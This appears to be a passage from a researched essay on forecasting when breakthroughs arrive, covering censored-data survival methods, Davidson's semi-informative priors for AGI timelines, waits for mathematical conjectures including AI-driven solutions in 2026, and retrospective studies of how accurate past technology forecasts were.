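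When there is no project plan to correct for optimism, a forecaster has to rely on how long people waited for other breakthroughs. Many of those breakthroughs still haven't happened, and a forecaster who leaves them out will predict too early a date.

### Searches that have not ended

Suppose ten fields each set out to invent something, and a forecaster looks at them today. The numbers are made up.

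| Field | Years of work | Outcome | Fields that worked at least this long | Estimated share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | success | 10 | 90% |
| B | 10 | success | 9 | 80% |
| C | 15 | open | 8 | 80% |
| D | 20 | success | 7 | 69% |
| E | 30 | open | 6 | 69% |
| F | 35 | success | 5 | 55% |
| G | 50 | open | 4 | 55% |
| H | 60 | success | 3 | 37% |
| I | 70 | open | 2 | 37% |
| J | 80 | open | 1 | 37% |

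The five successes took 26 years on average, with a median of 20. A forecaster who collects cases from a history of inventions will find only those five, because the slower fields have not yet succeeded. Counting the unfinished cases as if they had succeeded today raises the average to 37.5 years, which is still too low because each of those waits will be longer.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, treats the open cases as censored. Its standard tool, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, goes through the successes in order of waiting time. At each success, it multiplies the share still waiting by the fraction of fields that did not succeed at that point, counting only fields that had worked at least that long. Field D succeeded after 20 years. Seven fields, including D, had worked that long, so the share falls from 80% to 80%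 × 6/7, or 69%. Field C has worked for only 15 years, so it counts in the steps for A and B but not in this one. The share first drops below half at 60 years, so the estimated median is 60 years, three times the median of the successes.

The last column stops at 37%, and the data can't show whether the remaining fields will succeed late or never. The method also assumes that newer fields are about as likely to succeed at each age as older ones were. If the newer fields took on harder problems, the estimate is too early. No estimator can account for searches that people abandoned and forgot before anyone listed them.

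Lists made only of successes are easy to find. A supporting table in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives the dates when mathematicians posed and proved various conjectures. The first four in the table were proved 60, 78, 8 and 24 years after they were posed. Such a list suits a study of how knowledge grows, but using it to forecast when an open conjecture will be proved would repeat the mistake of averaging fields A, B, D, F and H.

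### A constant chance each year

The simplest model of these waits is the exponential distribution, which assumes a constant hazard rate. That rate is usually estimated by dividing the number of successes by the total years of waiting, including the years in fields still waiting for a breakthrough. For the ten fields, the estimate is 5/375, or 1 in 75 per year, which implies a mean wait of 75 years and a median of 52.

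For a single breakthrough that hasn't happened yet, the same calculation gives zero, even after one year of trying. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession avoids this. Let *p* be the unknown chance of success in each trial, and suppose that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the start. After *n* failures, the plausibility of each value is proportional to (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the average of *p* is

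chance of success in the next trial = 1/(*n* + 2)

This is the share of successes one would calculate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The chance that the next *m* trials also fail is a product in which almost everything cancels:

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

If each year since 1956 is a trial, AI researchers had failed to build AGI 64 times by the end of 2020. The chance of another 16 failures is then 65/81, so the chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2036 is about 20%.

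That figure comes from *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), which rejects it. Davidson points out that by the same rule, the founders of the field should have given themselves a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and 91% in the first ten. The ten-year figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. It is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly ones. The forecast for 2036 is much less sensitive to this choice, since monthly trials also give 20%. Its weakness is that it retains some of the initial optimism even after 64 failures.

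### A prior with some information in it

Davidson wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving. It defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The question is what someone should believe who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much effort went into AI each year and that AGI hadn't arrived. The answer depends on four inputs:

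- **First-trial probability:** the chance of success in the first trial, which Laplace's rule sets at 1/2.
- **Virtual successes:** a measure of how firmly one holds that initial belief. The fewer there are, the faster failures lower the estimate. Laplace's rule has one.
- **Start date:** the time from which failures count.
- **Definition of a trial:** a calendar year, or a certain amount of research or computing.

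With a first-trial probability of 1/*N* and *v* virtual successes, the chance of success in the next trial after *n* failures is

1/(*N* + *n*/*v*)

With one virtual success, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is

*m*/(*N* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

In the central calendar-year case, *N* is 300, *n* is 64 and *m* is 16, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379, or 4.2%. Without the 64 failures it would have been 16/315, or 5.1%. The difference is small because the forecaster already expected the search to take centuries.

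| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first 100 years | Chance by 2036, given none by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 9% | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 3% | 0.5% |

The first-trial probability matters more than any other input, and the evidence for it is thin. Davidson gave most weight to ambitious technologies that a scientific field had set out to build. Eleven successful examples took a median of 75 years. Because a sample of only successes has the same bias as the invented table, Davidson adjusted for it, taking 1/300 as a conservative figure and 1/50 as an optimistic one. The rarity of inventions that transformed work and society suggests a probability below 1/130, and mathematical conjectures suggest about 1/170. Davidson preferred a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100.

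The number of virtual successes matters less. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, fifty failures lower the annual chance to 1/150 with one virtual success, 1/600 with 0.1 virtual successes, and 1/105 with ten. Davidson thought the drop to 1/600 was too large and the drop to 1/105 too small, and preferred using between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes.

An early start date makes AGI very unlikely only if every year counts equally. If people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, thousands of years of failure reduce the chance of AGI by 2036 to 0.2%. But a year in the Bronze Age contained much less technological progress than a recent one. When Davidson weighted years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the years before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance came to about 3%.

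### Counting effort instead of years

Calendar years are a poor measure of effort in a field that is growing quickly. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI, measured in researcher-years. Davidson assumed that each 1% increase in total research improves the technology by a fixed percentage, and that each 1% improvement in the technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

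If research grows at a steady rate, every year contains the same number of such trials, and faster growth means more trials per year. Total American research effort grew by about 4.3% a year, and Davidson took this as the growth of a typical field. The best estimate for AI was 11%, based on the number of published papers. A year of AI research therefore contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field. The 64 failed years count as 160 typical years and the next 16 as 40, so the chance by 2036 is 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%. The extra future trials raise the estimate by more than the extra past failures lower it.

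The same conversion works for computing power, with a trial defined as a 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. From 1956 to 2020, the price of computing fell by a factor of about 10¹¹, while spending on the largest system rose from an assumed $1 to about $4.6 million. Davidson treated five doublings of computing power as worth one doubling of total research. At that rate, the growth up to 2020 counts as roughly 190 years in a typical field. If the largest system in 2036 costs $100 million to train, the growth from 2020 to 2036 counts as about 36 more years, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 7%. If it costs $100 billion, the growth counts as about 69 more years, and the chance is about 12%.

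Davidson's central figure for computing power was higher, at 15%, because it also averaged in models based on the computation done by a human brain or by evolution. Some of these models count failures only from when AI systems passed a certain amount of computation, shortly before 2020, so they include few failures to lower the forecast.

For the overall estimate, Davidson gave 30% of the initial weight to each definition of a trial and 10% to AGI being impossible, then moved weight towards the versions under which AGI by 2020 had been least likely. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Cautious inputs gave 1% by 2036, and aggressive ones gave 18%.

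These estimates are based on data up to 2020 and deliberately exclude everything known about what AI systems can do. Davidson suggested that readers who could rule out AGI before the end of 2025 should count those years as failures too, which reduces the 8% to 4.6%. After six more failed years, the calendar-year formula gives 10/379, or 2.6%, for the ten years to the end of 2036, regardless of how much progress AI has made since 2020.

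### A median without a mean

With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance that AGI takes more than *n* years of effort is

299/(299 + *n*)

The median is 299 years. For much longer waits, the formula is approximately 299/*n*, a power law with an exponent of 1, so the mean is infinite. If we count every wait above 10,000 years as 10,000, the average is about 1,060 years. Raising the limit to a million years increases the average to about 2,430, and it keeps growing as the limit rises. The model therefore has no expected date for AGI, but it does have a median date, which after 64 failures is another 363 years away, in 2383.

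Statisticians call this distribution of waits beta-geometric. The wait is geometric because each trial has the same chance *p* of success, and a beta distribution describes the uncertainty about *p*. The tail exponent equals the number of virtual successes. With half a virtual success, the chance that AGI takes over 10,000 years rises from 3% to 12%. With two, the mean wait is finite, at 599 years, but the chance of AGI by 2036 only changes from 4.2% to 4.7%. The number of virtual successes can therefore determine whether there is an expected date while hardly affecting the forecast for the next few decades.

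Any chance that a milestone is impossible also makes the mean waiting time infinite, but the median is finite as long as that chance is below a half. Suppose we initially give a 20% chance to AGI being impossible. After 64 failed years this rises to 23%, and the calendar-year forecast for 2036 falls from 4.2% to 3.2%. For Davidson's combined forecast, Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives a 10% chance of AGI by about 2044 and a median after 2100.

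### Are there really any trials?

The obvious objection is that research doesn't consist of independent attempts, because each year's work builds on the last. The model also implies that the first year of AI research was the most promising one, which nobody believes. Davidson agreed that the assumption is unrealistic but argued that it does little harm.

One reason is that the first-trial probability is meant to give sensible chances over 50 or 100 years, and need not describe the real first year. The choice of first year is also partly arbitrary. With one virtual success, a person who started at 1/10 and has seen ten failures holds the same beliefs as one who starts today at 1/20, and both will update in the same way on new failures.

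Davidson also tried models in which AGI needs several separate achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty. In these models, AGI is very unlikely in the early years, and its annual chance rises before it slowly falls. If the chance over the first hundred years stays at 25%, less probability in the 1950s and 1960s means more in later decades, so the forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. Models in which the achievements must come in a fixed order gave similar results, and after about 50 years their annual chances were within a factor of two of the simple model's.

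This reply is convincing only to someone who doesn't know how many achievements are still missing. Under Laplace's starting assumption, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% if one achievement is missing. If two independent achievements are missing, both must arrive in time, so the chance drops to 4%, and with three it is 0.8%. So evidence about what AI systems still can't do could matter more than all four inputs together, but the framework excludes it by design.

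Davidson's most general defence is that the beta-geometric can be treated simply as a family of distributions for the total effort AGI will need. The forecast then depends on the inputs and not on an assumption of independent trials. But the family is too narrow to represent a belief that AGI will probably come between 2050 and 2070. It also works badly if there is a point by which success is nearly certain. Suppose AGI needs at least 10²⁰ computing operations and has a 90% chance of needing no more than 10⁴⁰. With one virtual success and a trial for each tenfold increase, the model puts more than half of the probability below 10²³. The distribution has a long tail, so it must concentrate probability early to leave only 10% above 10⁴⁰. In such cases, Davidson recommends spreading the probability evenly over the powers of ten. For computing power, that gave a 15% or 29% chance of AGI by 2036,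 depending on spending, about twice as much as the model based on research effort.

### How long conjectures wait

Resolutions of mathematical conjectures are among the few breakthroughs with a usable record, since we know when most conjectures were posed and when many were resolved. They are a weak guide to inventions, and Davidson considered them the least informative of the reference classes for AGI, but they can be used to test the assumption of a constant hazard.

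In 2010 Arbesman and Courtland used the waits for 18 solved problems to forecast when someone would settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. They gave it about a 50% chance of being solved by 2024, but their sample was flawed because it left out problems that were still open. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, used a larger list from Wikipedia that included open problems. They could date 144 conjectures, of which mathematicians had settled 60.

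A constant hazard of 1% a year, meaning an unsolved conjecture has about a 1% chance of being solved each year, described most of the data reasonably well. It implies an average wait of 100 years and a median of 69. The number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year, roughly in step with the world's population, so most conjectures are young and the solved ones are mainly those that were solved quickly. By Hisano and Sornette's formula, the number of solved conjectures falls by about 3% for each extra year of waiting, the sum of the hazard and the growth rate. The average wait among solved conjectures is therefore 33 years, a third of the true average.

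In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a page by the research group AI Impacts, Bergal applied the Kaplan–Meier estimator to a similar list of conjectures, updated in 2020. The results closely fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. This is equivalent to a hazard of about 1/170 a year, the figure Davidson used.

Neither result shows that the hazard is constant. Hisano and Sornette found that a lognormal fitted about as well as the exponential. Its median is almost the same, at 67 years, but it gives a 5% chance of a wait longer than 500 years, compared with 0.7% for the exponential. They also stressed that the number of mathematicians had grown enormously. If old conjectures tend to be the hard ones, their hazard should fall with age, while a growing profession should push it up. These two trends could offset each other and produce a roughly constant rate.

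The lists are also biased in both directions. A conjecture that someone proves within a few years seldom becomes famous enough to appear on one, which makes the hazard look too low. Bergal notes that people may remember old conjectures better if someone solved them, which makes it look too high. The dates can also mislead. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 entries on an online list of problems posed by Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years before. A forecaster who used the date of the label change as the date of the solution would overestimate both the waits and the recent pace.

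Hisano and Sornette's own forecast for P versus NP also seems to ignore how long the problem had already gone unsolved. They gave a 41% chance of a solution by 2024, which is the chance that a problem posed in 1971 would be solved within 53 years at 1% a year. But they were writing in 2012, when 41 of those years had already passed without a solution. At the same rate, the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 years is only 11%. They mention the growing number of mathematicians as part of the calculation, but the annual chance would have to be more than four times as high to bring the forecast back to 41%.

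### When the hazard jumps

In 2026, past waiting times stopped being a guide to future ones. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems in mathematics within a few months. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

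An example with made-up numbers shows what such a jump does to a reference class. Suppose that 100 famous problems are open at any time and that mathematicians solve one a year, which matches Hisano and Sornette's hazard of 1%. After 30 years, AI systems solve 30 of the 100 in six months. On average, about 85 problems are open during those six months, which adds up to about 42 problem-years of waiting. Thirty solutions in that time give a hazard of about 70% a year, seventy times the old one. At the old rate, the expected number of solutions in those six months would have been about 0.5.

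Pooling all the waits into one class obscures most of this increase. Together, the two periods contain 60 solutions in about 3,040 problem-years, or 2% a year. A forecaster who added the new cases to the old ones would only double the estimated hazard, although the actual hazard had risen seventyfold. Sorting cases by age, as in the table of ten fields, doesn't help, because the jump comes at one moment in history and affects old and new problems alike.

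The solutions of 2026 were also not independent. Many problems were solved together because one kind of solver improved, just as all the tasks in a project can run late because they share a manager. They are therefore weaker evidence about the difficulty of each problem than 30 solutions by 30 unconnected groups would be. The same dependence made the older record less informative than its length suggests, because its thousands of problem-years all came from one era of mathematics, in which people did nearly all the work.

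A better definition of a trial might not have captured the change. Counting researchers or computing power raised Davidson's forecasts by a factor of two to four, because those inputs were growing faster than usual. But they grow fairly smoothly, so trials based on them produce a gradual rise in the hazard. A threshold more easily explains a sudden jump: many problems were a little too hard for AI systems until the systems improved.

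It would be just as careless to project a new rate forward. At 70% a year, the median remaining wait for a famous problem would be about a year. But the problems that AI has solved were presumably the easier ones for it, and the same systems have failed to solve the rest. The success rate also depends heavily on which problems are counted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's release of October 2026 contains papers on 372 open problems, 63% of which OpenAI counts as fully solved. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model fully solved roughly 6% of those it attempted. That is an extraordinary achievement, but it leaves a large class of problems that the model tried and couldn't finish. The average result took about three hours of computing, so the number of years a problem has been open is now a poor guide to how much work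 its solution needs.

The supply of problems is also changing. Tao (2026) argues that anyone can pose endless new questions, but few of them teach us anything, and the good ones could become scarce. A list of famous open problems drawn up in 2028 may contain mostly problems left unsolved since 2026 and questions too new to have a history. But the solvers are still improving, and a few months of data can't separate the two effects.

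Splitting each wait at the date of the jump corrects for such a change within a reference class. A problem that was open at that date counts as censored in the old period, and its wait restarts from zero in the new one. This gives a separate hazard for each period, though the newer one will be uncertain for some time. The split helps only after the jump has happened. In 2025, even the best reference class of conjectures would have implied that a famous problem had about a 1% chance of being solved in the following year.

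A forecaster can allow for a jump in advance only by assigning it a probability. Suppose a problem has a hazard of 1% a year, and each year there is a 5% chance that new methods raise this permanently to 70%. The chance that it is solved within ten years is then about 41%, compared with 10% if no jump is possible. Most of the 41% comes from the assumed 5% chance of a jump, which a forecaster cannot get from data on earlier waits.

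## Forecasts of new technologies outside AI

No one could have predicted the jump in mathematics from past waiting times, but someone who followed the field closely might have. People who forecast a technology usually know something about it, and many of the dates they predicted have now passed. If those dates were generally too early, it would make sense to correct for optimism even where there is no project plan to correct. Researchers who have checked old forecasts report hit rates from about one in ten to three in four. Much of that range comes from how they defined a hit, and with some definitions they could detect only one kind of error.

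### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts from industry and universities score each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (one that baffled the judges). A score of 3 meant the innovation might still arrive. A forecast counted as correct if its average score was 2 or lower.

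About 45% of the forecasts passed. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), the judges gave their highest ratings to the forecasts about cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. They gave their lowest to those about human hibernation, ground-based missile defence, and nuclear explosives for mining.

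The judges asked whether each innovation had arrived by 2000, so a forecast could miss by being too early or by naming something that will never come, but not by being too late. An innovation that arrived in 1970 still counted as a hit. A hit rate of 45% is therefore a sign of optimism only if Kahn and Wiener expected a higher one. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates, and Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that many to come true. A second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations, supports this reading. Kahn and Wiener gave these innovations odds of up to five to one, or 83%, so they must have thought the ones on the main list were likelier than that.

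Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field. He attributes the difference to the years of steady gains in capability and falling costs that computing had already shown by 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to extend.

### Weapons for 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report a much better record. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five 1990s sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by a defence analyst, a US Army study project and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), each judging only the fields they knew. The average score was 0.76.

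To decide whether a technology existed, Kott and Perconti used the technology readiness scale, which runs from basic principles at level 1 to systems proven in real operations at level 9. They counted a forecast as true if a complete system had been built and qualified in tests, which is level 8, or if the system was on sale or in experimental use in any technologically developed country. These capability milestones are easier to reach than widespread use, so a forecast about a weapon could count as true even if no army ever bought it.

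The test was also one-sided, like Albright's. Technologies that arrived ten years before the forecast date counted in the forecasters' favour. Kott and Perconti did not count technologies that appeared by 2020 but that no one had predicted, and they call this a profound limitation. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so that "possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available". That probably made the forecasters look more optimistic than they were.

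As in Albright's study, forecasts about information technology scored highest. The 38 forecasts about sensing, command and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, and the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Forecasts about weapons aimed at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50. Albright treats such differences as a sign that some fields are more predictable than others, and so do Kott and Perconti. But on a one-sided test, forecasts about any fast-moving field score high, whether or not the forecasters knew when things would happen. If computing advanced faster than everyone expected, forecasts about it would score very well on both tests even though the predicted dates were too late.

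Readiness levels would be more useful to forecasters if they came with a record of delays. Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2008) looked for such a record in spacecraft programmes and found that schedules slipped more when the technology was less mature at the start. Their data are probably the closest thing to a reference class for immature technology. But the data come from funded programmes, so an uplift based on them, like other uplifts, can only correct a schedule that already exists.

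### Comparing dates with dates

A series of studies for the US Defense Department recorded when forecast events happened, which is necessary for judging whether the forecasts were too early or too late. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) describes the first round, which covered about 300 technology forecasts. A 2012 extension extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents. The analysts could verify 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

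These studies counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30% of the forecast time, which means a lead-time ratio between 0.7 and 1.3. A ten-year forecast, for example, could be off by up to three years. According to Kott and Perconti, Fye and colleagues found that 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones. Fye and colleagues also found that the forecasts were too late as often as they were too early.

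Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, repeated the exercise for forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead and covered economics and population as well as technology. The forecasts came from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 by organisations such as NASA, the United Nations and the RAND Corporation. Of the 435 forecasts that the analysts could check, 35% succeeded. The rates were similar for technology forecasts (47 of 128, or 37%) and for forecasts from *The Year 2000* (12 of 32, or 38%). Mullins too concluded that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late.

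That conclusion covers only events that happened, because an event that hasn't happened has no actual date to compare with the forecast. The table splits Mullins's results to show how many forecasts the conclusion leaves out. It omits two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

| Method | Forecasts | Happened within 30% | Happened outside 30% | Had not happened | Average error where the event happened |
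|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | 58 | 10 | 9 | 39 | 6.3 years too late |
| Scenarios | 128 | 40 | 24 | 64 | 0.8 years too late |
| Models | 107 | 41 | 22 | 44 | 1.4 years too late |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 0.4 years too late |
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 38 | 14 | 26 | 0.6 years too early |

The experts' forecasts were largely optimistic, but the last column makes them look pessimistic because it leaves out the two thirds that had not come true. The predicted events that did happen came six years before the forecast dates. The omitted forecasts are the censored cases described in the previous section. Nearly all the forecasts came from a 1964 RAND study, so if one gave the year 2000 and the event still had not happened by 2018, its lead-time ratio was already at least 1.5.

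We can't count all 184 missing events as late, because some of the forecasts were about growth rates or population sizes in a particular year, not milestones that might still arrive. Mullins gives no split for technology alone. The safest reading is that the studies' even balance between early and late does not extend to all forecasts, and that the full set leans towards optimism by an unknown amount. Mullins also dropped 12 forecasts with errors of more than 23 years, apparently because the events came very late. That removed some of the most optimistic forecasts from the comparison.

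Some other findings from these studies are less secure than they look. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. In Mullins's sample, by contrast, the events that experts predicted happened a third of the time, compared with two thirds for quantitative trends, but many of the trend forecasts concerned city populations, which are easier to predict than inventions. Mullins also reports that every method beat an uninformed guess, which she calculates would succeed 21% of the time, but the experts succeeded only 17% of the time. The statistical test only failed to show that they were worse than guessing.

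Muehlhauser commissioned the Mullins study for Open Philanthropy and was disappointed by how little he could learn from it. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he doubts that the random guesses in either study are a fair comparison. He adds that old forecasts seldom state a probability and that the forecasters had little reason to be accurate. Many forecasts are also too vague to score. In 1964, for example, experts predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. This was either right or decades too early, depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions.

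When predictions are worded like that, a forecaster's measured accuracy can depend mostly on who scores them. Admirers of the inventor Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86% accuracy on a list of 147 predictions. Luu, who scored several well-known futurists, checked the same list and found 7%.

### The people who make the product

Cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells, has a fuller record of dated predictions than most technologies. In *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, Dullaghan collected 273 of them, mainly from companies in the industry and a few researchers. By January 2022, Dullaghan could judge 90 predictions about when the meat would be on the market. Ten were right, and the other 80 were all too early. Only one of the correct predictions looked more than seven years ahead, a 2010 statement that it would take "at least another five to 10 years".

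The first sale of cultured meat was in December 2020, when a private club in Singapore served chicken nuggets that the American company Eat Just made at a loss. In 2006, a scientist thought a product was attainable in five years, given the funding. That forecast had a lead-time ratio of 2.9, measured against the Singapore sale. In February 2018, the head of Eat Just announced a launch by the end of that year, and the ratio was about 3.4. An advocate's 2009 forecast that the technology could be commercial within ten years had a ratio of 1.1, which is nearly right but still listed as a miss.

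Even counting the sale as the milestone is generous, because volunteers who later tried to order the nuggets couldn't get them. The club told them it had ten portions a week, for Thursday lunch. With a stricter milestone, more of the predictions would be wrong and the ratios would be higher.

The companies may have known that their dates were too optimistic. Dullaghan suggests that they need optimism to attract money, staff and attention. If so, their dates were partly promotion, like the first budget of the Sydney Opera House. A former cultured-meat scientist blamed the delays on technical problems much harder than most people knew or would admit. The pandemic may also have delayed some launches, though not those promised for 2019.

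Later forecasters expected far less. In Rethink Priorities' *Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050*, a panel gave the industry a low chance of producing meat in large volumes. The Unjournal has since commissioned a review of that forecast (*Rethinking the future of cultured meat*), after people who may have a stake in the industry reported progress. It is too soon to know whether the panel overcorrected.

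### Doubters seldom publish a date

Someone who thinks a technology is impossible, or a century away, has little reason to predict when it will arrive. Anders Sandberg, who studies the future of technology, made this point about the cultured-meat predictions, saying that pessimists ignore such questions or are reluctant to name a year because the timing is so uncertain. The published dates therefore come mostly from optimists.

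This selection effect can be large. Suppose a milestone will arrive in 20 years, and that of 100 researchers, 50 privately expect it in 10 years and 50 in 30, so the group as a whole is unbiased. If 40 of the optimists publish their forecasts but only 5 of the pessimists do, 40 of the 45 published forecasts (89%) will be too early, the same share as for cultured meat. Selection could therefore produce such a record even if the field as a whole were unbiased, although it wouldn't explain why companies missed their own launch dates.

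The measured bias also depends on when forecasts are checked. Before a milestone arrives, only forecasts whose dates have passed can be marked wrong, and all of these are too early. Forecasts that will prove too late remain open. Dullaghan checked the predictions about a year after the first sale, when most of the longer-range ones were still open, so the study was bound to find mostly optimistic errors and therefore overstates optimism. Mullins's date comparison understates it because it leaves out events that have not yet happened.

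Extreme pessimism is the hardest error to find in published forecasts, because when nobody expects a technology, there is no forecast to score. Few sets of forecasts include predictions that something won't happen. In one that Kott and Perconti describe, researchers in 1981 predicted that nine of 18 possible developments in mental health care would occur within 30 years and that the other nine would not. They were right about 13, but 18 cases from one field can't establish whether optimism or pessimism is more common.

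### Forecasts that were too slow

In 1968 the electronics company RCA predicted that the United States might have as many as 220,000 computers by 2000. By 1989 the country had about 45 million. RCA had assumed that computers would stay large, expensive and difficult to operate, much as earlier forecasters had expected every car to need a skilled driver.

Solar power is a more recent example of forecasts that were too slow. Meng and colleagues (2021) compared past expert estimates of energy costs with actual costs in 2019 and found that solar power had become cheaper than the experts expected. Solar panels are physical goods, so forecasts can be too slow outside computing too. Like computer chips, though, they are mass-produced and had been falling in price for decades, a trend the experts expected to weaken.

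*Futurism's Track Record*, an essay based on wide reading rather than a systematic count, suggests that educated opinion almost always greatly underestimates what will become technically feasible. It suggests that futurists judge feasibility better but often give dates that are too early. If this is right, whether a study finds optimism or pessimism will depend on whether it samples futurists or other people.

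### One tournament, both errors

A forecasting tournament avoids much of the selection problem because the organisers choose the questions and doubters have to answer them too. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of June to October 2022, participants forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, along with nearer-term developments in the same fields. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, of whom 89 were experts and 80 were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments. Over four stages, they could earn rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

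The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the answers to the 38 of 172 questions that were known by mid-2025. For the AI questions, the table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual result. For the other two questions, it gives each group's median forecast for 2024. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU consists of exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts.

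| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | higher than expected |
| AI score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | higher than expected |
| AI score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | higher than expected |
| AI reaches gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | happened |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
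| CO₂ captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The same participants underestimated the pace of progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen cost two thirds more than the superforecasters' median forecast and more than twice the experts'. Carbon capture plants removed about a thirtieth of what the superforecasters expected and a sixtieth of what the experts expected. General optimism or pessimism about technology can't explain errors in both directions.

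The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on all six questions. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

The four AI misses are not fully independent, because rapid improvement in large language models raised all three benchmark scores and probably helped with the Olympiad as well. They are better evidence of one large surprise than of four separate failures. The contrast with climate technology may also reflect the type of question rather than the field. The AI questions were about what a system could do, while the price of hydrogen and the tonnes of captured CO₂ depend on companies financing and building plants. The forecasters may have expected capabilities to improve too slowly and deployment to happen too quickly, regardless of the field. Questions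 about AI deployment would help separate these explanations.

Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend, although both groups of forecasters did far better than educated members of the public. Taking the median of all forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median was probably somewhat better than assuming no change, but it did not beat extending the trend.

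This result is weaker evidence for extending trends than it seems. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules are hard to beat on both. The comparison also pooled all the topics, so it does not show that extending a trend would have predicted the AI results. The result still puts the burden of proof on forecasters who depart from a measured trend, as the solar experts did.

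The next questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. Their accuracy so far does little to show which view to trust, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

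### What goes with early and late dates

Forecasts tend to be too early when they come from the people developing the technology, especially if they are also raising money for it. The evidence from cultured meat is one-sided because of how Dullaghan gathered it, but missed launch dates at individual companies don't depend on selection in the same way, and they are consistent with the planning fallacy. Forecasts also seem to be too early when the milestone requires new plants and paying customers, as with hydrogen and carbon capture. The evidence for this second pattern is weaker because it comes from a few technologies and, counter to the pattern, RCA's forecast of computer deployment was far too low.

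Forecasts that set a date too late are most common where performance or cost has been improving steadily for a long time and forecasters expect the improvement to slow. Computers, solar power and the AI benchmarks all fit this pattern. So does the high score of information technology in the studies by Albright and by Kott and Perconti, if it reflects speed as well as predictability. But people remember these successes because the trends continued. A fair test would need a list of steep trends drawn up in advance, including those that later stopped. Extending a trend can also lead to error. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil extended the trend in human life expectancy and wrongly predicted that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year.

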